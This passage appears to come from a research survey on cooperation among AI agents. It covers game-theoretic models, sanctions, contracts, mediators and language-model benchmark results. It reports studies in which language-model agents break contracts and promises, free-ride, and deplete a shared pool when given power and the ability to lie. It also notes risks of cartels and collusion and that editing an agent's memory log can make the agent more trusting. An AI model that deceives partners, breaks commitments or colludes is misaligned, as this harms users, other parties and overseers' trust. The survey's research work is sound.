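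Visibility can also favour spite. In an example from Alger, two agents fish in the same lake, and each agent's effort reduces the return on the other's. Two selfish agents each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful agent, which counts half of its rival's payoff as a loss, fishes harder. A selfish rival that recognises the spite cuts its effort to 3.87, and the spiteful agent earns 16.02, so spite can invade a selfish population. If the rival could not see the spite and kept its effort at 4, the spiteful agent would earn only 15.75.

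In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) let concern for others evolve in a population of 10,000 initially selfish agents. Each agent sees how much its partner cares and plays an equilibrium of the resulting game, but only material payoffs affect reproduction. Cooperation evolved in prisoner's dilemmas where R + P is greater than T + S, such as the example with R = 8 and P = 4. In that example, agents with a concern weight between 1/4 and 2/3 cooperate with more caring partners but defect against selfish ones, so being selfish lowers an agent's payoff.

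Even so, the level of cooperation keeps rising and falling. The conditional cooperators sometimes fail to cooperate with each other, so unconditional cooperators earn more and replace them. Selfish agents then exploit the unconditional cooperators and multiply, until conditional cooperators recover and the cycle starts again.

In the running example, R + P (7) is less than T + S (10). Moderately caring agents are therefore in a game of chicken and yield to selfish ones, which take over. Salahshour and Couzin report this limit, but it seems to conflict with their claim that evolving concern solves all the known strategic problems of two-player, two-action games.

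Agents may also use what they see to choose partners. Wang and Wu find that agents that simply maximise the pair's combined payoff can fail, because they accept an unfair share of it. Agents that value only interactions with their own type, and maximise the combined payoff within those, prevail even when goals are hidden. Because they are reluctant to deal with anyone else, the population sorts into like-minded pairs. These agents cooperate well but have no concern for outsiders, and sellers' agents with these goals could form a very durable cartel.

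In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models play hunter-gatherers whose moral types were either visible or hidden. Over 20 runs in four settings, selfish agents did badly, while agents that cared about everyone, or about those who reciprocated, had the most stable survival. This result follows partly from the simulation's design, because selfish agents by definition give their offspring no care, and newborns typically need food from their parents to survive.

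All the models with visible goals assume that agents cannot fake their goals. If an agent could display a caring goal and still defect, others would treat it as caring and it would collect the temptation payoff. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that allowing richer strategies than maximising a fixed utility undermines the case that concern for others is stable, although the resources needed to learn and run such strategies may matter too.

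### Artificial agents that change other players' incentives

A designer may control some of the agents in a group and hope to influence the rest. In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) simulate a public-goods game in which artificial agents replace some of a player's neighbours. The 1,024 players represent people and evolve over 10,000 generations. The artificial agents follow one of three policies.

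- *Always contribute.* The total contribution rises, but the players are no more willing to contribute. The net cost of contributing is the same however many others do it.
- *Do what the player sets.* Players evolve to make the agents contribute while withholding their own contributions, since they gain from the agents' contributions and pay nothing for them.
- *Copy the player.* Players start to contribute at a lower multiplier than before.

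Copying works because each contribution brings others with it. If a proportion ρ of a player's N − 1 neighbours copies it, contributing one unit returns m/N from the player's own contribution and the same again from each copy. Contributing pays if

m ≥ N / (1 + ρ × (N − 1))

With no copying agents, the multiplier m has to be at least N. If all the neighbours copy the player, any m of at least 1 is enough. In the four-agent game with m = 1.6, half the neighbours have to be copying agents. The game also requires a concern weight of one half, because a selfish player whose neighbours copy it half the time faces the same sum as a player that values each neighbour's payoff half as much as its own.

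The model makes copying look easier than it would be in practice. Every artificial agent copies the same central player, perfectly and at once, and only that player's payoff counts in that game. Suppose a real group of four has two players and two copying agents. The formula assumes that both agents copy whichever player is deciding, so a player who contributes one unit gets back 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and gains by contributing. If only one agent copies each player, a contributed unit returns only 0.8, so both players withhold.

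### Selecting prompts

Researchers have begun to run these tests on strategies that language models write. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and simulated selection among them. A bias towards cooperation appeared in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Huynh and colleagues also applied selection to mixed populations of models in the collective-risk game.

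The outlook is worse in large, anonymous groups, where nobody can single out a defector. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of three models and a prompt for either a collective or a selfish strategy. Users played 20-round games and imitated one another by the Fermi rule for 2,000 generations. The "efficiency" columns below show total welfare on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

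| Game | Collective prompts, groups of 4 | Collective prompts, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to *group selection*. Selfish users may do best within each mixed group, but groups of only collective users do so well that others copy them. Such groups arise by chance much more often with four members than with 64.

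Their own checks give this explanation little support. Having users play 16 games per generation instead of four should average out lucky groupings and weaken group selection, but it hardly changed the results. The multiplier was 2 for both group sizes, so each unit contributed to the public good returned 0.5 to its contributor in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64. The stronger temptation not to contribute in large groups may explain part of the difference. Reciprocity may explain more of it, because one agent's choice is a third of what each of its partners sees in a group of four and only 1/63 in a group of 64.

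Selection also worked against collective prompts in the small public-goods groups, though less strongly than in large groups. Their share was 40%, below the 50% that each of the two prompts would average without selection. Stronger selection generally reduced the share further.

Collective prompts held a majority only in the shared-resource game, in which users harvest a stock that regrows. But 84% of users in that game's small groups ended up with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and they were split almost evenly between collective and selfish prompts. Gemini's strategies preserved the resource in groups of four with either type of prompt, so selection there acted mainly on the choice of model and hardly at all on the prompt.

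## Adding sanctions, contracts and mediators

Selfish prompts spread most in Willis and colleagues' large groups, where no agent could single out a free-rider and punish it. A designer can change the game so that free-riding has consequences even in large groups. An institution or the other agents can punish free-riders, or the agents can sign binding contracts or have a mediator act on their behalf. These measures all use resources, which the designer has to weigh against the value of the extra cooperation.

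### How large a fine has to be

In the four-agent public-goods game, an agent gains 0.6 for each unit it withholds, so the expected fine has to exceed 0.6 per unit. If an inspector detects only half of all cases, the fine has to exceed 1.2 per unit. If the inspector also wrongly fines contributors 10% of the time, contributing reduces the chance of a fine from 50% to 10%, so the fine has to exceed 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. At a fine of 1.5, contributors lose an average of 0.15 per unit to wrongful fines.

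Some agents can't pay a large enough fine. An agent that withholds all 10 of its units gains 6, so with 50% detection the fine has to exceed 12. But if nobody else contributes, the agent has only its own 10 units, so its expected fine is at most 5 and universal withholding remains an equilibrium. To prevent this, the designer has to raise the detection rate above 60% or require a deposit from the agents' owners. A deposit also lets the designer fine an agent that exists for a single task.

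A fine of just over 0.6 is enough to deter an agent that works out its own best reply, but it may not stop free-riding from spreading. Members of a group get equal shares of the pot, so a free-rider earns 1 more than the contributors in its group for each unit it withholds. If operators copy the top earner in each group, the expected fine has to exceed 1. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the gap in earnings when agents compare themselves with a wider population. For groups of four drawn from a population of 100, the gap is 0.61.

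### What enforcement costs

Full contribution raises the group's total from 40 to 64, so an inspector that costs 24 or more leaves the group no better off than if nobody contributed. A fine that deters everyone costs nothing beyond the inspections, because nobody has to pay it, but the institution has to pay a reward every time an agent contributes. At 0.6 per unit contributed, rewarding all four agents takes 24. If this money is simply transferred, the group's total doesn't change. If administration uses up half of what the institution spends, it has to spend 48 to deliver 24, and the 24 lost cancels the whole gain from cooperation.

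Earlier researchers mostly looked for the cheapest way to reach a given level of cooperation with such incentives. Nguyen and colleagues instead maximise welfare, defined as the population's total payoff minus the institution's spending. They prove that the best incentive is either zero or close to a target given by a simple formula. An institution may therefore do best to tolerate free-riding, even if it could afford to stop it.

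In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025), an institution either rewards all the cooperators or punishes all the defectors, whichever is cheaper at the time. Punishment reduces welfare twice in this model, because the institution spends money and the punished agent loses payoff that nobody else receives. Rewards can still be more expensive when most agents already cooperate. If both are equally efficient, the institution should reward when cooperators are in the minority and punish when defectors are. This assumes that the institution knows how many cooperators and defectors there are.

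### Punishment by other agents

Agents can also give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in experiments published in 2000 that such punishment sustains cooperation among people playing a public-goods game. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites their work alongside a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which people chose to move to groups with sanctions. Agents can reward contributors instead, and *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes that under some conditions rewards work at least as well as punishment, with a smaller loss to the group.

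Suppose each unit that an agent spends on punishment takes 3 units from its target. The other agents must spend just over 2 units in total to outweigh the 6 units that an agent gains by withholding 10. In a single-round game, a selfish agent will never punish a free-rider, because it gains nothing by doing so afterwards.

If punishment would make the free-rider contribute in another round, each of the three contributors stands to gain 4. Each would rather spend 2 on punishing than let the free-rider off, but would prefer that one of the others did it, so they face a volunteer's dilemma. If they decide independently and at random, each punishes 29% of the time and the free-rider escapes in 35% of cases. Punishing reduces the group's total payoff by 8 (2 from the punisher and 6 from the target), while each round in which the free-rider contributes adds 6. The group therefore benefits only if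 the free-rider contributes for at least two more rounds.

Punishing free-riders is thus itself a public good, and agents that leave it to others are *second-order free-riders*. One remedy is to punish them too. If a punisher spends 1 to take 3 from its target, a threat that costs others 0.67 to carry out can make an agent spend 2 on punishment, and a further threat that costs 0.22 can make those others carry out the first. These costs shrink quickly, so at the higher levels slight concern for others may be enough to make agents punish. But the method can enforce any behaviour, good or bad, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

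Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested Boyd and Richerson's strategies on eight agents run by Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. The agents ate in groups of four and split the bill, so ordering the expensive meal counted as defection. Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four strategies.

- *Moralists* ordered the cheap meal and punished defectors, agents that failed to punish defectors, and agents that failed to punish those.
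- *Punishers* ordered the cheap meal and punished only defectors.
- *Easy-going cooperators* ordered the cheap meal and never punished anyone.
- *Reluctant cooperators* ordered the expensive meal until somebody punished them, and cooperated from then on.

After each meal, agents could copy a more successful strategy by the Fermi rule. The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each, using two starting mixes of strategies. Reluctant cooperators took over from both starting mixes when the size of the punishment was left to the model. When the researchers instead set the punished agent's loss at three or six times the punisher's, reluctant cooperators died out and only moralists and punishers remained.

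The size of the punishment affected the results, but so did chance, because each setting had only eight agents and one run. In one mix the moralists displaced the punishers at a ratio of 6 to 1 but not at 3 to 1, and in the other mix it was the reverse. The simulations are also weak evidence of whether language models would choose to punish, because the prompts told the agents when to punish and the agents always obeyed. None of them had to decide whether punishing was worth the loss to themselves.

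Language models that choose whom to punish may punish the wrong agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage to a public-goods game did not increase cooperation among language-model agents of any size tested. With models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters (all small by current standards), agents that contributed more received more punishment. Some people also punish contributors, to a degree that varies between societies. Punishing contributors weakens deterrence, as the inspector's mistakes do, because punishment deters free-riding only to the extent that free-riders are more likely to receive it.

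A central institution can avoid the second-order problem by collecting the cost of enforcement in advance. If an inspector costs 4 a round and each of the four agents pays 1, full contribution leaves them with 15 each instead of 16, still well above 10. Each agent would prefer the other three to pay, so the designer can make payment compulsory or hire the inspector only if all four agree to pay. In the second case, refusing lowers an agent's payoff from 15 to 10.

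### Contracts

Contracts also require everyone's agreement. Tewolde and colleagues define a contract as a set of payments between players that depend on what each player does and take effect only if all players sign. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, an agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
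|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is now dominant, as it is for any payment above 1. In general, the payment has to exceed both T − R and P − S. In the running example these are 4 and 1, so it has to exceed 4. Signing is also in each agent's interest, since each gets 2 if both sign and 1 if either refuses. If both sign, neither has to make the payment.

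Contracts can also help where threats cannot, as with the relaying device that moved within range of the receiver. A contract that pays the relaying device more than 0.1 and less than 1 per message makes both devices better off.

Contracts like these work only if someone enforces them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract as customer and supplier, then carry it out over several weeks with nothing forcing them to comply. Depending on the model and setting, the models broke the contract with a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of episodes, and they still did so when the terms were easier. Instructing them not to defect, or adding institutional incentives, reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned considerably less.

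An enforcer needs a record of what the parties agreed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested several forms of contract in a board game where players need each other's chips to reach a goal. In one form, a language model turned the agreement into structured data that a program could execute, and a player that could not deliver a promised chip scored zero for the whole game. In another, a model acting as judge reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. The judge can handle looser wording, but the parties have to trust its interpretation.

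Agents also have to be willing to join an agreement. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) model an institution that can spend a fixed budget on getting agents to join or on getting them to comply. Rewards for compliance produced more coordination than punishments for breaking the agreement. The institution can punish only agents that have joined, so punishment makes joining less attractive, while rewards for compliance make it more attractive.

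### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that chooses an action for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule the agents know in advance. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. One agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
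| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent delegates. It is therefore *weakly* dominant, meaning at least as good as every alternative in every case and better in some. The defection clause is essential because if the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and a defector could exploit it.

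The mediator lets each agent cooperate only if the other does, which neither agent can arrange alone when they choose simultaneously. It does this without transferring money or imposing penalties. But an agent that expects the other to defect gets 1 whether it delegates or not, so both agents may go on defecting.

In larger groups, one player who refuses to delegate can undermine cooperation through a mediator. In Tewolde and colleagues' public-goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5, each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. If only two delegate and the mediator contributes for them, they get 1 each and the third player gets 2. The mediator therefore has to withhold contributions unless all three delegate.

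### Comparing the mechanisms

CoopEval (Tewolde et al., ICML 2026) compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game.

- In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Undercutting leads both players down to 2.
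- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two models, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and tested every combination of models three times. For repetition and reputation, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8, and the models saw the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each player proposed a design, the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning design.

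Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms can work in theory. If every player prefers some outcome of a game to one of its equilibria, each mechanism has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as that outcome, supported only by threats that players would actually carry out. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough probability that play continues, and reputation requires a full record that includes what each agent's past partners had done before. The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

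The table shows the models' average payoffs on a scale from universal defection (0%) to full cooperation (100%). The last column shows the average for all four games after simulated selection had made the more successful models more common.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
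| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation (also past partners' records) | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated with any regularity, about half the time in every game except public goods. Contracts did best on average, mainly because of the public-goods game, where mediation was less effective because some players did not delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. One sound proposal for a contract or mediator was usually enough, and the players tended to vote for it, so not every model had to be good at designing them.

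The average payoff under contracts can be high even when there are large transfers between players. In the public-goods game, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen's was 1.78, more than it would have got under full cooperation. These figures varied a lot between runs, but they show why a designer should check each player's payoff as well as the total.

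Cooperation fell from 59% under repetition to 32% or less under reputation, where partners changed every round. Giving the models more information about past partners reduced cooperation further. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so they hardly rewarded good behaviour. However, the test may understate how well reputation can work, because the models received raw histories without a shared norm for judging them. In Peña and colleagues' analysis, such a norm is what makes reputation stable.

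Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost complete. This is encouraging, but selection acted only on the six original models. A full test of resistance to invasion would also introduce an agent designed to exploit the survivors.

The ranking also depends on the game. When Tewolde and colleagues ran a stag hunt as a check, contracts did worst, with an average payoff of 4.3, compared with 4.7 to 5.0 for the other mechanisms. Agents in a stag hunt need only reassurance that the others will cooperate, and the contracts evidently confused some of the weaker models.

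### Enforcement in a busier market

The ranking changed again in a more complicated setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents run by DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one good and needed the other two. An agent could defect by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. After rounds 50, 100 and 150, the researchers added programs that always defected. The table gives the honest agents' average total payoff.

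| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50 (no added defectors) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choosing trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator with warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| None (communication only) | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Punishment by other agents | 189 | 685 |

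Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts available, compared with 12,563 with no mechanism, and broke 21% of the contracts that came due. They needed contracts less than the players in CoopEval's single rounds did, because they traded repeatedly with the same seven to nine neighbours and could see each neighbour's record. Repetition already gave them much of the incentive to cooperate, and contracts mostly added steps at which a deal could fall through.

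Ng and Shen attribute peer punishment's last-place finish to second-order free-riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others, and cite work in which reasoning models often free-rode even with sanctions available. But free-riding of this kind should have left agents about as well off as those with no mechanism, and they earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before any of the added defectors arrived. It seems more likely that they used the sanctions and harmed one another, or that having the option distracted them from trading. Each mechanism was run only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, though this one is large.

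### What each mechanism presupposes

A designer can rule out some mechanisms before testing them, because the setting lacks something they need.

| Mechanism | Identifiable agents | Observable actions | Enforceable transfers or penalties | Trusted third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | partners recognise each other | by the partner | no | no |
| Reputation | names that last | by future partners, or through a record | no | to keep the record, if it is shared |
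| Peer punishment | punishers know whom to target | by the other agents | a way to reduce another's payoff | no |
| Central fines | the institution knows whom to charge | by the institution | yes | the institution |
| Contracts | known parties | by the enforcer | yes | the enforcer, and a judge if the wording is loose |
| Mediation | the mediator knows who has delegated | no | no | the mediator, with power to act for agents |

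Repetition and reputation do little to restrain agents that exist for one task, but contracts and mediators can work in a single interaction. Mediation has the fewest requirements, because the mediator acts for the agents and doesn't have to find out afterwards what they did. But an owner has to give the mediator control of the agent's choice, which may be unacceptable if the choice involves confidential information or a large sum of money.

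### Relying on institutions or on goodwill

Tewolde and colleagues favour mechanisms because these can work among agents that care only about their own payoffs. Training or prompting agents to be considerate helps only where developers and users choose to do it, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out, and an owner whose agent exploits considerate ones has little reason to make it considerate. Users may also have good reasons not to want a generous agent. Wyse and colleagues give the example of someone who shares their bank details with an agent and would not want it to give their money to charity.

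The same contract that helps two relaying devices could also hold a cartel together, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms might help agents collude. Rules are also limited to cases that somebody foresaw and that an enforcer can tell apart. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that when contracts cannot distinguish all the relevant circumstances, some welfare is lost that no common mechanism can recover. It proposes agents that also give weight to others' welfare. Language models do not reliably fill gaps in contracts themselves. In Sajja and colleagues' catering game, they added clauses for unexpected events only when prompted to.

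Suppose the network's operator pays 0.2 for each relayed message because relaying normally costs 0.1. A few messages cost 0.3 to relay, but the operator cannot identify them and pays 0.2 for these too. Delivery is worth 1 to the sender, but a selfish device drops these messages because it would lose 0.1 by relaying one. A device relays them if its concern weight is above 0.1, whereas without the payment the weight would have to be above 0.3.

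## Running the games with language-model agents

The thresholds in earlier sections assume that we know an agent's preferences, but nobody sets a concern weight in a language model. How the model treats other players depends on its training and its prompt, so researchers have to observe how it plays. A program describes the game in words, the model replies with an action, and the program calculates the payoffs and adds them to the next prompt.

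Researchers also have to choose what goal to state, if any, what story to present the payoffs in, who the other players are, how long the game lasts, how much of its history the model can see, and which behaviour to count as good. Some of these choices change the results as much as switching to a different model does.

### The story and the stated goal

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, now old, in a simulation called MoralSim. Each model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated two-player public-goods game, once in neutral wording and once in each of three stories. In the first story, two business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings honestly. In the second, two rival companies can gain users by training their products on data that violates people's privacy. In the third, two makers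 of a household cleaner can save money by harming the environment.

The other player was a program that always cooperated or always defected. In half the configurations, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. Two games, four wordings, two opponents and two survival rules make 32 configurations. The researchers gave the models no goal.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral wording | Cooperation, moral stories | Moral stories, with a cooperator | Moral stories, with a defector |
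|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 76% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 82% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% | 55% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% | 29% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 14% | 2% |

The values in the last two columns are calculated from two averages in the paper: how often a model cooperated and how often it matched its partner's previous move. These values are approximate because the second average leaves out the first round.

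Every model cooperated more when the game was framed as a moral story, but cooperation rates still ranged from 7.9% to 76.3%. The highest rate is not obviously the best. Tit-for-tat would have cooperated just over 50% of the time, because half its partners always defected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to tit-for-tat, while GPT-4o-mini treated the two kinds of partner almost alike. Cooperating regardless of the partner may still be right in the privacy and household-cleaner stories, since users and the environment benefit whatever the rival does, but it is harder to defend when a business partner keeps breaking the contract.

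The models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story, perhaps partly because of the payoffs. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, a company that violates privacy while its rival does not gets 75% of the users instead of 50%, and the rival gets 25%. The violator gains exactly what its rival loses, so even an agent with a concern weight of 0.9 for its rival would defect against a cooperator. The reason to cooperate is to protect the users, who are not players. Backmann and colleagues instead suggest that the contract story led to more cooperation because it presents the players as partners, whereas the other two stories present them as competitors.

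Every model also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game. In a check on two models, paraphrasing the prompt changed the cooperation rate by only about 2 percentage points on average.

Giving a model a goal is a stronger intervention than giving it a story. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, and nearly all of them defected in single-round games. The models were following instructions, so the result is much better evidence of how they would act for users who give such instructions than for a user who simply asked them to handle a negotiation.

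### Rewards and punishments

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also left the goal open. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game modelled on the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them among its members. In one group, members could then spend tokens to take three tokens away from another member or to give another member one. The program shuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

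The four models without built-in reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for the people in the original experiment. None of them free-rode, defined as giving 5 tokens or fewer. The reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and free-rode in 69% of its decisions, and its contributions eventually fell to zero.

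The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished at all. Punishment reduces the group's total because it destroys four tokens (the one spent and the three taken away), while a reward only moves a token from one member to another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 5 tokens more per round than GPT-4o but earned slightly less, 46.8 against 48.1. Its contributions alone would have brought it about 51, so punishment probably explains the shortfall.

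But these groups consisted of copies of one model, and the copies that relied on rewards were already contributing. In a group of seven, a member that withholds its 20 tokens gains about 15. We cannot tell from self-play whether a few rewards would get a determined free-rider to contribute.

### Promises that cost nothing to break

Many agents will be able to announce their intentions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six single-round games with three to five players. Each model saw what every player had publicly promised, then chose its real action in private. On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest (29%) and Gemini 3 Flash the most (68%).

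The researchers, not the models, had made these promises, and the prompt told the model to maximise its payout. The games were played only once, so breaking a promise had no later consequences. Promises barely restrained most of these models when they had no other reason to keep them.

A useful baseline is an agent that ignores its own promise and looks only at the rules and the other players' announcements. The tests covered every possible promise, so this agent would break half of its promises in the three games with two actions and five-sixths in the three games with six actions, or 66.7% overall if each game counts equally. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7% at every group size, and GPT-5 broke 63.9%.

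Shi and colleagues also recorded who would gain if the other players kept their word. Models benefited themselves in 73% of cases where they could do so without harming the group, but in only 38% of cases where they could do so only at the group's expense. This suggests that models put some weight on the group's interests, although the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games.

Breaking a promise "without harming the group" can harm the group if every player does it. In the volunteer's dilemma used in the test, a volunteer gets 0, a player who holds back gets 1 if somebody else volunteers, and everyone loses 5 if nobody does. If three players have all promised to volunteer, any one of them can back out without harming the others. But if all three are copies of one model and reason the same way, they all back out and each loses 5. This could not happen in the test because it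 had only one real player at a time.

A second model classified most of the 20,428 explanations of broken promises as showing little or no awareness of breaking one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is unreflective payoff-seeking rather than deliberate deception. That may be right, but the prompt called for only brief reasoning, and a short answer can omit something that influenced the agent's choice.

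### How long the game lasts and how much the agents remember

Repetition should make cooperation easier, and more memory should help agents tell good partners from bad ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Curse* with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two or three copies of a model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the agents the probability of another round, such as 99%, and instructed them to aim for a high long-term total. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

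With no history, the models mostly defected, as theory predicts. A short history usually increased cooperation a great deal. A longer one reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while in the other 10 cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

| Model and game | Cooperation, last 2 rounds visible | Cooperation, last 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 21% |
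| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 89% | 8% |

One reason is that a long record usually contains at least one mistaken defection. If two agents each defect by mistake 1% of the time, a two-round record contains no defection 96% of the time, but an 80-round record only 20% of the time. An agent that holds every visible defection against its partner therefore becomes much less forgiving as its memory grows, and its own retaliation adds more defections to the record.

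To check that the models were not just confused by long prompts, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried. They also paired agents that saw two rounds with agents that saw 80, and the agents with the longer memory cooperated less. This is convincing evidence that the content of the record matters, and it means that anyone who can edit an agent's log can make the agent more trusting.

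Son and colleagues found the opposite with their learning agents, which cooperated more when they saw five or ten past moves than when they saw one. Those agents could choose their partners, so a longer record helped them avoid defectors. Liu and colleagues' agents had to keep the same partner and could respond to a bad record only by defecting.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on explanations from the public-goods game that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the games, including three it had not been trained on. The researchers had selected the explanations for their style of reasoning, not for the action chosen, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned either to look ahead or to cooperate whatever happens. Playing it against an opponent that always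 defects would help to show which.

### Giving one agent more power

In all these games, the players have equal powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested the effect of unequal powers. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30. Its payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool after everyone has taken their share. The remainder then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool is lost for good if less than $12 remains. Taking $3 therefore raises an agent's payoff in that round by 0.25 and lowers the payoff of each of the other three by 0.75.

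In the unequal versions, one agent moves last and can see what the others took. That agent is either a "boss", who has the same $30 limit as everyone else, or a "king", who can take everything left. In the final version, the king also tells the others how large the pool is and can lie about it. The prompts encouraged neither cooperation nor greed. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per cell.

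| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

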